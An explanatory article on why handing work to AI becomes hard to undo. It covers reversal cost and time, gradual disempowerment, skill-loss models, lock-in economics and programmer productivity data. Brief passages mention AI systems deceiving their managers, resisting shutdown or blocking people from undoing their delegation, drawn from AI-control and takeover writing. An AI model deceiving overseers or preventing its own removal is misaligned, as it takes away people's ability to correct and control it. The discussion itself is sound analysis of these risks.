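# Why handing work over to AI can become hard to undo

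## What it means for delegation to become hard to undo

Delegation means giving an automated system a task or decision that people used to handle. An insurer delegates when software settles claims that clerks once settled, and an airline delegates when an autopilot flies the cruise. Both remain free to take the work back. But some writers on AI think that taking it back gets harder the longer the arrangement lasts, and that with very capable systems it could get so hard that nobody does it, even with good reason. They are describing a ratchet, a process in which each step towards delegation is easier to take than to reverse.

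Reversal means returning a delegated task to people. An organization that replaces one automated system with another has only switched suppliers, because the task is still automated. If a bank drops one company's chatbot for a competitor's, this shows that it can change vendors, but it is very little evidence that its staff could still answer the telephones.

Two quantities describe how hard a reversal is. Reversal cost is everything the organization loses by going back, including the expense of rebuilding, lower output while people relearn, and any lasting disadvantage against rivals. Reversal time is how long it takes before people can again do the task well enough. Money can reduce reversal cost more easily than reversal time, because an organization can't hire people with ten years of experience if no one alive has it.

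Several forces are thought to push both numbers up. Skill fades because practised people stop practising (deskilling) or because newcomers never learn what a machine did for them during training (never-skilling). Some of the lost skill is tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but cannot fully write down. The institutions that passed the skill on, such as training schools and junior posts, disappear because there is no one to train. Firms invest in equipment built around the machine, sometimes with no controls for a person. A firm that returns to slower or more expensive human work loses ground to rivals that do not. The law may make the system part of the standard of care, the level of care below which a person or firm is negligent. Companies and officials who have come to rely on the system defend it politically. Where these forces are strong, the result is path dependence, in which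 early and sometimes small differences determine the long-run outcome. The usual protection is a manual fallback, a way for people to do the task when the automated system is unavailable.

### The reversal condition

Going back is worthwhile only if the harm it would avoid (*H*) exceeds the reversal cost (*C*). It is possible only if the reversal time (*T*) is shorter than the time the organization can survive while nobody does the task well enough (*S*). An organization can meet one condition but not the other. For example, a hospital might be willing to pay any price to restore a lost skill but have no way of treating patients in the meantime.

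An example with invented figures shows how an office can come to fail both tests. A claims office employs 60 handlers, who each decide 20 claims a week, or 1,200 in all. It hands the decisions to an AI system. Some time later, its managers find that the system underpays one class of customer, a fault that will cost $3 million in compensation and fines if they keep the system. The office can carry a backlog of 15,000 claims before the regulator suspends its licence.

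| | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers still able to decide claims | 40 | 6 |
| Recruitment and training | $0.2m | $1.6m |
| Restoring software and procedures for people | $0.1m | $2.4m |
| Lower output during relearning | $0.5m | $4m |
| Customers lost for good to cheaper rivals | $0.2m | $4m |
| **Reversal cost** | **$1m** | **$12m** |
| **Reversal time** | **13 weeks** | **78 weeks** |
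| Weekly growth of the backlog before recruits are ready | 400 claims | 1,080 claims |
| Time until the backlog reaches 15,000 | about 37 weeks | about 14 weeks |

In year one, the office goes back to human handlers. It spends $1 million to avoid $3 million of harm, and the new handlers are ready long before the backlog becomes dangerous. In year five, the same fault does the same damage, but the managers' sensible choice is to keep a system they know is faulty. Even a fault costing $20 million would not change that if they had to stop the system at once, because the office would lose its licence more than a year before new handlers were ready. The reversal time has grown, and the survival time has shrunk because so few people remain to handle the work in the meantime.

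The office has two ways around this. It can leave the system running while people retrain, and then how long it could survive without the system no longer matters, only the cost. This works if the software is merely expensive or mediocre, but not if people are afraid to leave it on. The office can also switch suppliers. If a competing product without the fault costs $2 million, the managers should buy it, but they will be just as dependent as before.

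This matters if an AI proves untrustworthy. Much of the writing on AI control is about whether a system would resist shutdown. In the claims office, people can still shut the system down, but the consequences would be too severe for them to do it.

Evidence that a system is untrustworthy will often be ambiguous, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the managers suspect that the system is deceiving them in a way that would eventually cost $20 million, and that they could shut it down in time. If they give the suspicion a probability *p*, the expected harm avoided is *p* × $20 million, so a shutdown is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds *C* divided by $20 million. That threshold is 5% in year one and 60% in year five. A 25% chance that the system is deceiving them would therefore easily justify a shutdown in year one but not in year five.

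Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, count a case like this as a loss of control even though the AI has not seized control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One way to lose control is to lose the ability to change goals. An organization that has bought an expensive AI system may later want a different goal but keep the old one because replacing the system would cost too much.

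### How the idea developed

The worry that handing work to machines could become hard to undo is older than computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which grew out of his article "Darwin among the Machines", describes a country whose people got rid of their machines while they still could, for fear of what the machines would become.

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people no longer have that option. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) describes how everyone in the story depends wholly on a single Machine. When a woman named Vashti complains that her music has become imperfect, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus tells her only that it will forward her complaint in its turn. People then get used to the flawed music, as well as smelly bath water and bad poetry, until the collapse. Forster adds the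 slow lowering of standards to the idea. In terms of the reversal condition, people notice less harm while going back becomes harder, and both changes weaken the case for reversal.

The modern version reached a wide audience through Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage that had troubled him in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results, though people never surrender power and the machines never seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". The passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured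 a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

The passage does not explain why people would not stop halfway. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave part of an explanation in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected automated systems to pursue easily measured goals, such as reported crime or paper profits, with growing skill, while human reasoning lost its influence over where society was going. Some states might slow their adoption of these systems, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. He also described a point after which society could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems go wrong together. Avoiding that point would take a large and deliberate effort to reduce dependence on machines, which he warned "might itself be very expensive".

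Two years later, in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to taking on 100 billion employees who together are far more powerful than humanity. He said people would have no other options, and the system could also stop them from undoing the changes. These are different kinds of lock-in, because an AI that blocks its own removal has to be both capable and opposed to its owners, while the ratchet in the claims office requires only that going back cost more than anyone can pay.

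### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The fullest statement of the case is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system plotting to take it. The argument has six steps.

The argument begins with the claim that these large systems now serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. It then attributes this to two kinds of human influence. People steer the systems openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people in order to function. Labour receives around 60% of American GDP and consumer spending makes up around 70%; states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second, implicit influence is easy to underrate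 because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Third, if AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both holds weaken. A strike achieves little against an employer that can use machines instead. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens. Fourth, where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people did. Fifth, failure spreads. For example, companies enriched by AI can use their money to shape law and public opinion, which enriches them further. Sixth, therefore, if the economy, the state and culture all drift together, people end up unable to command resources, influence outcomes or perhaps even secure their own survival.

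Kulveit and colleagues describe two pressures that make delegation harder to reverse. The first is competition, since firms that insist on strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage against firms that do not. The second is what they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect a task to be automated, firms stop paying to train for it and students stop choosing it. Going back therefore starts to become harder before anyone has delegated anything, and the shortage of skilled people then becomes a reason to automate.

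Remedies have their own problems. If a government supports displaced workers out of AI profits, it gains economic leverage over citizens whose taxes it no longer needs, which shifts the weakness from the economy to the state. Rules that require human oversight sacrifice some of the value AI could have produced, and the incentive to evade them grows with the amount lost. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they believe intervention is still possible.

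The argument describes incentives coherently and does not depend on AI being malicious. But it is conceptual. Its evidence consists largely of parallels, such as oil states and the tobacco industry's lobbying, and it includes no estimate of what reversal would cost in any sector. It also depends on AI competing with people across nearly all cognitive work, since earlier automation of narrow tasks left people other work to move to. Its first step is disputable too, because anyone who thinks that governments and media already serve narrow interests will doubt how much there is to lose, or will conclude that the decline began long before AI.

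The largest gap is between depending on AI and being permanently unable to reverse that dependence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the path into three transitions: authority is transferred to AI, human agency erodes, and people lose any realistic means of restoring it. They insist that each transition needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not show that people have lost control permanently, because they may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

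### When delegation does no harm

Most delegation has never troubled anyone. Hardly anybody can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but Chin and colleagues point out that people with matches are better at lighting fires than their ancestors were. Calculators did much the same for multiplying large numbers. From such cases, the researchers conclude that delegation is harmless when the delegate is reliable and the skill it replaces matters in only a few contexts.

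The test explains why delegation that is hard to reverse is not necessarily bad. Teaching a whole population to make fire by hand again would be extremely expensive, but it would avoid almost no harm, so there is no reason to consider it. People also do not need control at every level. A delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers and still gets the parcels delivered. Chin and colleagues argue that people can likewise lose control of lower-level tasks and keep control of the goals those tasks serve.

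In the claims office, though, the two halves of the test depend on each other. The managers learn that the system is unreliable only if someone can look at a claim and see that the payment is wrong, and the office has stopped using that skill. Anyone can check a calculator by hand or against a second calculator, and it will work the same way next year. An AI system may change with each update, and the claims change too, so a system the office judged reliable when it adopted it can become unreliable without anyone noticing.

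Delegation is also harder to undo when many organisations rely on the same few suppliers. By late 2025, according to an estimate that Chin and colleagues cite, three companies accounted for 88% of the market through which businesses connect their software to large language models. A failure at one of them could affect many claims offices at once. Each office might reasonably judge that it will seldom need its old skill, but all of them might need it in the same week, and they could not then borrow experienced handlers from one another.

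Chin and colleagues recommend that organizations give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, return to the last useful point if the AI does worse than what it replaced, and keep a fallback plan in case they stop using it altogether. An employer should be able to demote or fire an AI as it would a member of staff. This advice is sound in the office's first year, but by the fifth it helps only if the office can still return to an earlier step because it has kept paying handlers to decide claims that the AI could have decided for less.

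## Mathematical models of reliance and skill loss

The claims office example assumed that the number of capable handlers fell from 40 to 6. Mathematical models replace that assumption with rules for how people learn, forget and choose whether to use AI, and calculate the results. Running the same rules without the AI shows whether people would recover their skills.

### How reliance and skill drive each other

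Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow a person who faces many similar tasks, does some of them alone and gives the rest to an AI. Two numbers describe the person. Skill, *h*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible unaided work. Reliance, *r*, is the share of tasks the person delegates. The AI has a fixed skill, *a*, on the same scale. The person's skill changes over time according to this equation:

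dh/dt = h(1 − h) × [(1 − r)(1 − h) − Δrh]

The term (1 − r)(1 − h) represents learning, which comes only from the tasks the person still does and is greater when there is more left to learn. The term Δrh represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and the skill there is to lose. Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor h(1 − h) slows change when h is near 0 or 1.

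Reliance has its own equation:

dr/dt = κr(1 − r) × [(1 − h)² − (1 − a)²]

Here (1 − h)² is the penalty for the person's errors and (1 − a)² is the penalty for the AI's. Reliance grows while the AI does better and shrinks while the person does better, and κ sets how fast it changes. The person considers only current results, not the skill they will later lose by delegating.

If something holds reliance, r, fixed, the loss of skill can be reversed. Skill settles at (1 − r)/(1 − r + Δr) from any starting level between 0 and 1. With Δ = 2 and r = 0.3, it settles at 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Anyone who then lowers their reliance will settle at a higher level of skill.

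Once reliance can respond to results, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no reliance and no skill with total reliance. Between them lies a saddle, a point where skill and reliance stay constant but almost any small change sends the person towards one outcome or the other. Skill at the saddle must equal the AI's skill, *a*, because the person and the AI perform equally well only at that level. Reliance must be (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa), because learning and forgetting cancel only there. In Huang and Vishnoi's default case, the AI has skill 0.5 and Δ is 2, so the saddle lies at skill 0.5 and reliance one third. People who start above a boundary running through the saddle end up with no skill, while people who start below it end up with full skill. The boundary rises with skill because more skilled people can delegate more and still end up with full skill.

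Suppose two learners both start at skill 0.4, but one delegates 20% of tasks and the other 30%. Solving the equations numerically with the default κ = 3 gives opposite outcomes. The lighter user becomes more skilled than the AI while still delegating only about a quarter of the work, then gradually stops using it. The heavier user improves to about 0.43, but by then reliance has grown so much that forgetting outweighs learning, and skill falls towards zero. If that learner had kept reliance at 30%, skill would have settled at 0.54, slightly above the AI's.

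Recovery is harder when the AI is better. With AI skill at 0.8, the saddle moves to learner skill 0.8 and reliance 0.11. The boundary never falls as the learner's skill rises, so at skill 0.4 it can be no higher than 0.11, and the learner who delegated 20% and previously recovered now loses all skill. This happens because a better AI takes longer to overtake, and reliance grows the whole time. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never shrinks the region that ends in low skill. As the AI approaches perfection, that region expands to include every starting point with any reliance.

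Huang and Vishnoi prove that a learner who starts below the AI's level will eventually perform worse than the same learner would have without AI. In their simulations, this happens much later when the AI is very good, so the damage can stay hidden for longer. The proof depends on the generous assumption that unaided practice takes everyone to perfect skill while the AI stays short of it. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) summarizes a related model of workers by Bondi and Johnson, who found that standard productivity measures can overstate the long-term benefit of AI because they do not fully account for changes in skill.

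### A threshold for AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, start from similar ideas but add social pressure. In the same letters, their equations are:

dh/dt = α(h + ε)(1 − h)(1 − r) − βhr

dr/dt = r(1 − r) × [γ(a − h) + δr]

Learning happens at rate α and forgetting at rate β. The factor (h + ε) makes people learn faster when they already know something. The relearning floor ε, set at 0.01, represents what education can still give to people who have lost the skill completely. In the reliance equation, γ measures how strongly people respond to the AI's advantage, and δ measures how much they copy others who delegate.

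Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation. Everyone started with a skill near 0.8 and delegated about 10% of tasks. When the AI's skill was below 0.80, average human skill stayed above 0.80. Average human skill ended at 0.59 with an AI at 0.85, at 0.16 with an AI at 0.90, and below 0.05 with an AI at 0.95. The drop is steepest when the AI's skill is near 0.85, which Park and colleagues call a critical threshold. Under other settings, the threshold ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

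It would be easy to read this as a danger level for AI, but the equations contain no such level.

Unless the AI is perfect, full skill with no delegation remains a stable outcome, and a population that starts close enough to it stays there. The 0.85 figure therefore depends on where the simulated people began, which was just below it, and on the random variation that pushes some of them over the boundary. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

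They also tested a rule that people must do some share of tasks without AI. With an AI at 0.9, the results were:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues correctly report that a 20% practice rule preserves 92% more capability than no rule, but very little capability remains without the rule. The simulated people started at 0.8 and lost more than 60% of their skill even with the 20% rule. Only the 40% rule kept them above half of full skill. Accidental practice had a similar effect. In a separate set of simulations, final skill rose from 0.13 to 0.35 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm and its workers, and finds that as AI failures become rarer, the firm has to keep workers more engaged to maintain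 their skill.

The amount of practice people need depends heavily on how fast they forget. In Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed reliance, 20% practice keeps skill at only 0.11 when Δ is 2, but at 0.5 when Δ is 0.25. A claims office setting a practice requirement would first have to measure how fast its handlers forget.

### Would people recover without the AI?

Park and colleagues' most alarming claim, that the loss of skill is practically irreversible, conflicts with their own skill equation. They write that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of sustained practice without it to recover.

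Suppose a ban sets reliance to zero. The forgetting term disappears, which leaves:

dh/dt = α(h + ε)(1 − h)

Collecting everything that contains *h* on the left gives:

dh / [(h + ε)(1 − h)] = α dt

The fraction on the left equals [1/(h + ε) + 1/(1 − h)] / (1 + ε), and both parts integrate to logarithms. The time needed to climb from skill h₀ to skill h₁ is therefore:

t = 1/[α(1 + ε)] × ln{(h₁ + ε)(1 − h₀) / [(h₀ + ε)(1 − h₁)]}

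With ε = 0.01, the expression inside the logarithm for a rise in skill from 0 to 0.5 is 0.51/(0.01 × 0.5), or 102. Its logarithm is 4.62, and dividing by 1.01 gives a time of about 4.6/α. For a rise from 0.25 to 0.5, the expression is (0.51 × 0.75)/(0.26 × 0.5), or 2.94, and the time is about 1.1/α. Reaching half of full skill therefore takes about four times as long from zero as from a quarter of full skill.

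At the learning rate in the simulations, 0.05 per step, these times are 92 and 21 steps. Park and colleagues estimate about 2,000 steps for the climb from zero, or 100/α. Their figure equals 1/(αε), which would make sense if skill kept growing at its slow initial rate. But in their equation people learn faster as they know more, so the early growth is exponential. A separate analysis in the same paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 for the same floor, far closer to 92 than to 2,000. Recovery is also not much slower than the loss, since total delegation takes 130 steps to lower skill from 0.5 to 0.01 at their forgetting rate of 0.03.

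Huang and Vishnoi's equation behaves similarly. When reliance is zero, skill recovers from any starting level above zero, and it takes about 5.6 of the model's time units to rise from 0.01 to 0.5.

In both models, the loss of skill is hard to reverse mainly because people keep relying on the AI. People with no skill keep using it because it does far better than they do. A short ban would not solve this, because reliance starts to grow again if people at skill 0.5 regain access to an AI at 0.9. A safe ban would have to last until people could match the AI, which takes about 135 steps from zero skill by the same formula.

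The exception is a skill that nobody is left to teach. Cutting the floor to a tenth of its value adds only about 2.3/α to the recovery time, but if both the floor and skill are exactly zero, learning never starts. Real institutions could also run short of teachers well before that point. The equation leaves this out because it gives everyone the same floor no matter how few experts remain.

The derivation does not give a recovery time in years, because that depends on α. Park and colleagues' fit to school test scores puts α at 0.013. If the unit is a year, the climb from zero to 0.5 would take about 350 years, in line with their claim of centuries. But schools bring children from almost no mathematics to the tested level in about ten years, so an α of 0.013 can hardly describe how fast people learn from a teacher.

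### Where the numbers come from

Park and colleagues calibrated their forgetting rate to education, medicine, navigation and aviation. For each domain, they chose the rate that reproduces one observed decline, such as the 17% lower exam scores of students who had practised with GPT-4 or the 21% fall in endoscopists' detection rate after 12 weeks with AI. One adjustable number can always match one measurement, so these fits cannot confirm the equations, as they acknowledge. The 0.85 threshold comes from simulations that use separate baseline rates for learning and forgetting, not the fitted rates.

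Park and colleagues infer some of the declines from data that do not measure lost skill. In a simulator, 38% of airline pilots failed basic awareness tasks, and Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of skill because nearly all the pilots could once do the tasks. Even if they could, the failure rate does not show how much skill they lost. Suppose pilots' scores are spread evenly between 70 and 100 and the pass mark is 70. If every pilot loses 11.4 points, 38% of them fail, but the average score falls from 85 to 73.6, a loss of only 13%. With a different pass mark, the same loss could produce almost any failure rate. For navigation, Park and colleagues treat a correlation of −0.68 between satellite navigation use and spatial memory as consistent with a 30% decline, but a correlation measures how closely two things move together and cannot by itself give the size of a decline.

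Their main empirical test uses PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. They fitted the skill equation to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for reliance. With three parameters, the equation accounts for 95% of the variation. It also has a lower (better) score than simpler curves on BIC, a criterion that penalizes models for each extra parameter. But the equation also needs a starting score for each country. The comparison counts 15 such values as parameters of the exponential curve and apparently none for the equation. Counting them would add about 69 points to the equation's BIC, more than its lead of 20 to 26 points.

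The decline in scores also has many possible causes. The average across the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs PISA, fell by 11 points in the 15 years to 2018 and then by 17 points in the next four years, which included the pandemic's school closures. All of these tests took place before ChatGPT was released. The 2025 round showed further declines in reading, mathematics and science, according to Euronews' *Pupils getting worse at reading, maths and science, PISA study shows* (2026). AI may have contributed by then, but Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) lists it alongside shorter attention spans and the lack of teachers. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish causation.

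Park and colleagues place real AI systems on their scale by dividing an AI's benchmark score by an expert's and averaging the result over four tests, in general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57, GPT-4 gets 0.86 and GPT-4.1 gets 0.96, so AI would have reached the threshold in March 2023. This is a poor measure of capability at work. An exam question comes with the facts needed to answer it, while a claims handler has to notice that a document is missing or that a customer's story has changed. Park and colleagues therefore treat the ratios as upper bounds. But people also delegate because AI is fast and cheap, which test scores leave out, so the ratios may understate how strongly people are inclined to delegate. Park and colleagues also cap each ratio at 1, so their scale cannot show when an AI outperforms experts. Their model changes most in that case, because full human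 skill is no longer a stable outcome.

### Which assumptions produce a ratchet

Poor calibration does not affect the mathematics, so the models can still show which assumptions are enough to make handing work over to AI hard to undo, though not whether real workplaces meet those assumptions.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, two stable outcomes exist only when the AI performs better than someone out of practice but worse than someone at full skill. If the AI is worse than someone out of practice, people stop using it and recover their skill. If it is as good as someone at full skill, any initial reliance, however small, leads to dependence. For tasks where AI has reached that level, the model predicts that people will keep their skill only if something other than current performance limits their reliance.

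How much skill survives disuse can therefore determine whether reliance on AI becomes locked in. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) studies a population in which people copy those who are doing better. The model includes crowding, which means AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. Lock-in arises only if skill erosion outweighs crowding. In the main example, where unused skill can fall to zero, adoption jumps once the benefit of AI reaches 0.925, measured against 1 for expert work, but does not fall back until the benefit drops to 0.325. If skill never fell below 0.8, the paper's formula implies that the same amount of crowding would prevent lock-in.

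*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) finds a similar gap in a closely related model and traces it to the speed of relearning. Without crowding, experts take up AI only when its value exceeds 1, the value of their own work. A population that has lost its skill returns to unaided work only when the value of AI falls below about 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 0.49, so people go back sooner, but the speed of forgetting does not affect it. Relearning speed matters because the first people to give up AI start with almost no skill, and they must improve before losing patience if others are to copy them. A period of low prices can therefore leave a population dependent on AI after prices have risen again.

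Other assumptions almost entirely determine the result. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats AI assistance and human effort as perfect substitutes, so more assistance automatically means less effort and lower skill. Huang and Vishnoi also tried a version in which people learn from the AI's answers. If that learning is half as strong as forgetting, dependent users end up with a third of the AI's skill instead of none, but the model still has two possible outcomes.

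These models leave out much of what makes reversal difficult for an organization. They don't include pressures such as a backlog of claims or the possible loss of a licence, so they estimate how long reversal would take but not how long the organization could survive in the meantime. They also treat reliance as a response to performance. If people discovered that an AI was untrustworthy and valued its work at nothing, reliance in Huang and Vishnoi's model would fall and skill would return, though slowly if little of it was left.

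*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies the same kind of feedback to governments. In the model, officials focus on visible crises and neglect slow risks, hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow, and lose the expertise they would need to challenge those decisions. In the simulations, this becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. No government like this exists yet, so these estimates can't be calibrated against data and are best read as consequences of the rates Sahoo chose.

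Predictions about individual skill would be easier to test. Huang and Vishnoi propose tracking how much people delegate while regularly giving them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. If the model is right, people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should diverge, and a short period of compulsory practice should help some of those near it keep or regain their skill. If early reliance has no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled, that would be evidence against the model. So far, they have demonstrated the procedure only on synthetic data.

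## Economic models of why one organization cannot go back alone

In the claims office's fifth year, $4 million of the $12 million reversal cost came from customers lost to cheaper rivals. In economic models, such losses can keep every firm in an industry dependent on AI even if all of them would rather not be.

### A game between two insurers

Suppose two rival insurers each decide whether to keep enough practised claims handlers to take the work back from an AI. In this example, which uses invented figures, each insurer would earn $10 million a year before three adjustments. Keeping the handlers costs $2 million a year (*K*). An insurer without them loses an average of $3 million a year to AI failures (*F*). If only one insurer keeps its handlers, it has to charge more, and customers worth $3 million a year in profit (*G*) move to its rival.

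| Yearly profit (A, B) | B keeps handlers | B delegates fully |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps handlers** | $8m, $8m | $5m, $10m |
| **A delegates fully** | $10m, $5m | $7m, $7m |

Each insurer would earn $1 million a year more if both kept their handlers than if both delegated. But each earns $2 million more by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

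The trap exists only when the cost of failures, *F*, lies between *K* and *K* + *G*, here between $2 million and $5 million. Below $2 million, the handlers aren't worth keeping and delegation does no harm. Above $5 million, each insurer keeps its handlers whatever its rival does.

Removing the trap requires closing the $2 million gap between *K* + *G* and *F*. A common rule can do this by fining any insurer without enough handlers more than $2 million a year. A premium for human work can also close the gap, if customers pay an insurer with handlers at least that much extra. So can liability, if making the insurer compensate customers for harm they now bear adds more than $2 million to its expected losses. Liability is weak against rare disasters, though, because a bankrupt insurer cannot pay for all the damage.

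Two patient insurers might both hold off from delegating without any of this. The first to delegate earns an extra $2 million for a year, but if its rival then delegates for good, that costs it $1 million in every later year. An insurer that values next year's profit at more than two thirds of this year's would lose overall by going first. But the threat of a rival following works only if each insurer can see what the other is doing, and it is much weaker in an industry of 30 firms, where one firm's delegation may go unnoticed.

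If both insurers go back together, neither loses customers to the other, and each gains $1 million a year. Rebuilding in year one costs each insurer $0.8 million, including the claims office's other costs, which the gain repays in about ten months. In year five, rebuilding costs $8 million, which takes eight years to repay. A rule requiring firms to go back together may therefore have few supporters later, even among firms that regret having delegated.

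### How early adopters commit later ones

In most industries, firms adopt a technology one after another and can see what earlier firms chose. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled such choices in 1989 for technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful to each user as more people adopt them. As *Competing Technologies* (2010) describes the model, one kind of adopter naturally prefers technology A and another prefers B, but both also consider how many people already use each.

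Arthur's subject was competition between technologies. The model also fits a choice between AI and people if each depends on shared support. When more insurers use AI, more consultants know how to install it, and when more insurers employ handlers, there are more training courses and experienced recruits. Suppose some insurers value AI at 20 and people at 15, others have the opposite values, and each earlier adopter adds 2 to the value of the option it chose. Seven insurers choose in turn:

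| Order | Natural preference | Value of AI | Value of people | Choice | Total (AI–people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 20 | 15 | AI | 1–0 |
| 2 | AI | 22 | 15 | AI | 2–0 |
| 3 | People | 19 | 20 | People | 2–1 |
| 4 | AI | 24 | 17 | AI | 3–1 |
| 5 | AI | 26 | 17 | AI | 4–1 |
| 6 | People | 23 | 22 | AI | 5–1 |
| 7 | People | 25 | 22 | AI | 6–1 |

The sixth insurer prefers people but chooses AI, because AI's lead of three adds 6 to the value of AI and the insurer's own preference is worth only 5. Every later insurer will choose AI too, so the lead can only grow. If the three insurers that prefer people had chosen first, all seven would have chosen people. The early insurers did not intend to commit the later ones to AI, and had no reason to consider them.

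If the two kinds of insurer arrive at random in equal numbers, AI's lead is a random walk, which will eventually reach three on one side or the other. One technology's market share must then go to zero, as *Dynamic modeling of competing technology designs, pricing and consumer dynamics* (2007) explains. Reaching that lead takes nine insurers on average in the example. If each adopter adds 1 instead of 2, the necessary lead doubles to six and the average wait quadruples to 36 insurers. *Competing Technologies* reports the same sensitivity in simulations of 10,000 adopters, in which lock-in often did not occur when network effects were halved.

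The returns to adopting AI can also decrease as more organizations adopt it. For example, an insurer that keeps its claims handlers may be able to hire experienced ones cheaply for a while after its rivals lay theirs off. According to *Fashion, fads and the popularity of choices* (2016), small early differences cancel out under decreasing returns instead of accumulating. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, crowding causes decreasing returns by making AI-assisted work less valuable as it becomes common.

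### Whether lock-in to a worse system lasts

*Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (2009) concludes from Arthur's model that a locked-in market does not normally return to balance. In the example, an insurer that prefers human work will go back alone only if it finds a fault in the AI that outweighs AI's lead among the other insurers. With a lead of 20, the fault would have to reduce the AI's value to the insurer by more than 35, well above the 20 that the insurer gets from human work before counting the effect of other insurers' choices.

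The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that lasting lock-in to a worse technology is rarer than such models suggest. If a better technology exists, someone can make money by moving people to it. Its owner can sell it cheaply at first or pay early customers to switch, and large buyers can agree to move together. An outcome that looks bad may also be the best available once switching costs are included. On this view, the claims office makes no mistake by keeping its faulty system in year five. Its managers made a mistake earlier only if they could have foreseen the problem.

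This objection is much stronger for switching between AI suppliers than for returning to human work. Arthur's model deals with "unsponsored" technologies, which have no owner to promote them. An AI company can sell at a loss to win over an industry because it expects to profit later. Nobody owns human claims handling, so nobody could recover the cost of paying a whole industry to return to it.

The objection also applies to the example's arithmetic, which assumes that every new adopter adds the same benefit forever. If the benefit from other users levelled off at 4, it could never outweigh a preference worth 5, and each insurer would keep choosing what it preferred. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) applies Arthur's reasoning to digital infrastructure, where the benefits of a shared network are easy to see. It would take data to show whether they are as strong for an insurer choosing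 between software and staff.

### How much programmers would lose

Programming offers some of the best evidence on the size of the competitive penalty, because companies record nearly everything programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered staff to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they are added to the product. Ten months after the order, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month each, up from 21.2.

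AI may not have caused all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. They place AI's effect on the company's output somewhere between these two figures. If the company gave up AI and its developers returned to their old pace, it would therefore lose between a third and a half of its pull requests. The company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. In code projects begun before 2022, the estimated increase was only about 12% and was not statistically significant.

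The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, so the extra output was not obviously bad. But this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet, and people were looking less closely. The company had sped up coding and then automated part of code review to keep up. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. To return to about 39% at the new volume, people would have to write nearly twice as many of these reviews.

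Developers can write much more code with AI without giving customers proportionately more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. The full set of AI tools raised commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%. By these figures, a developer who gave up AI would make 64% fewer commits but only 23% fewer releases.

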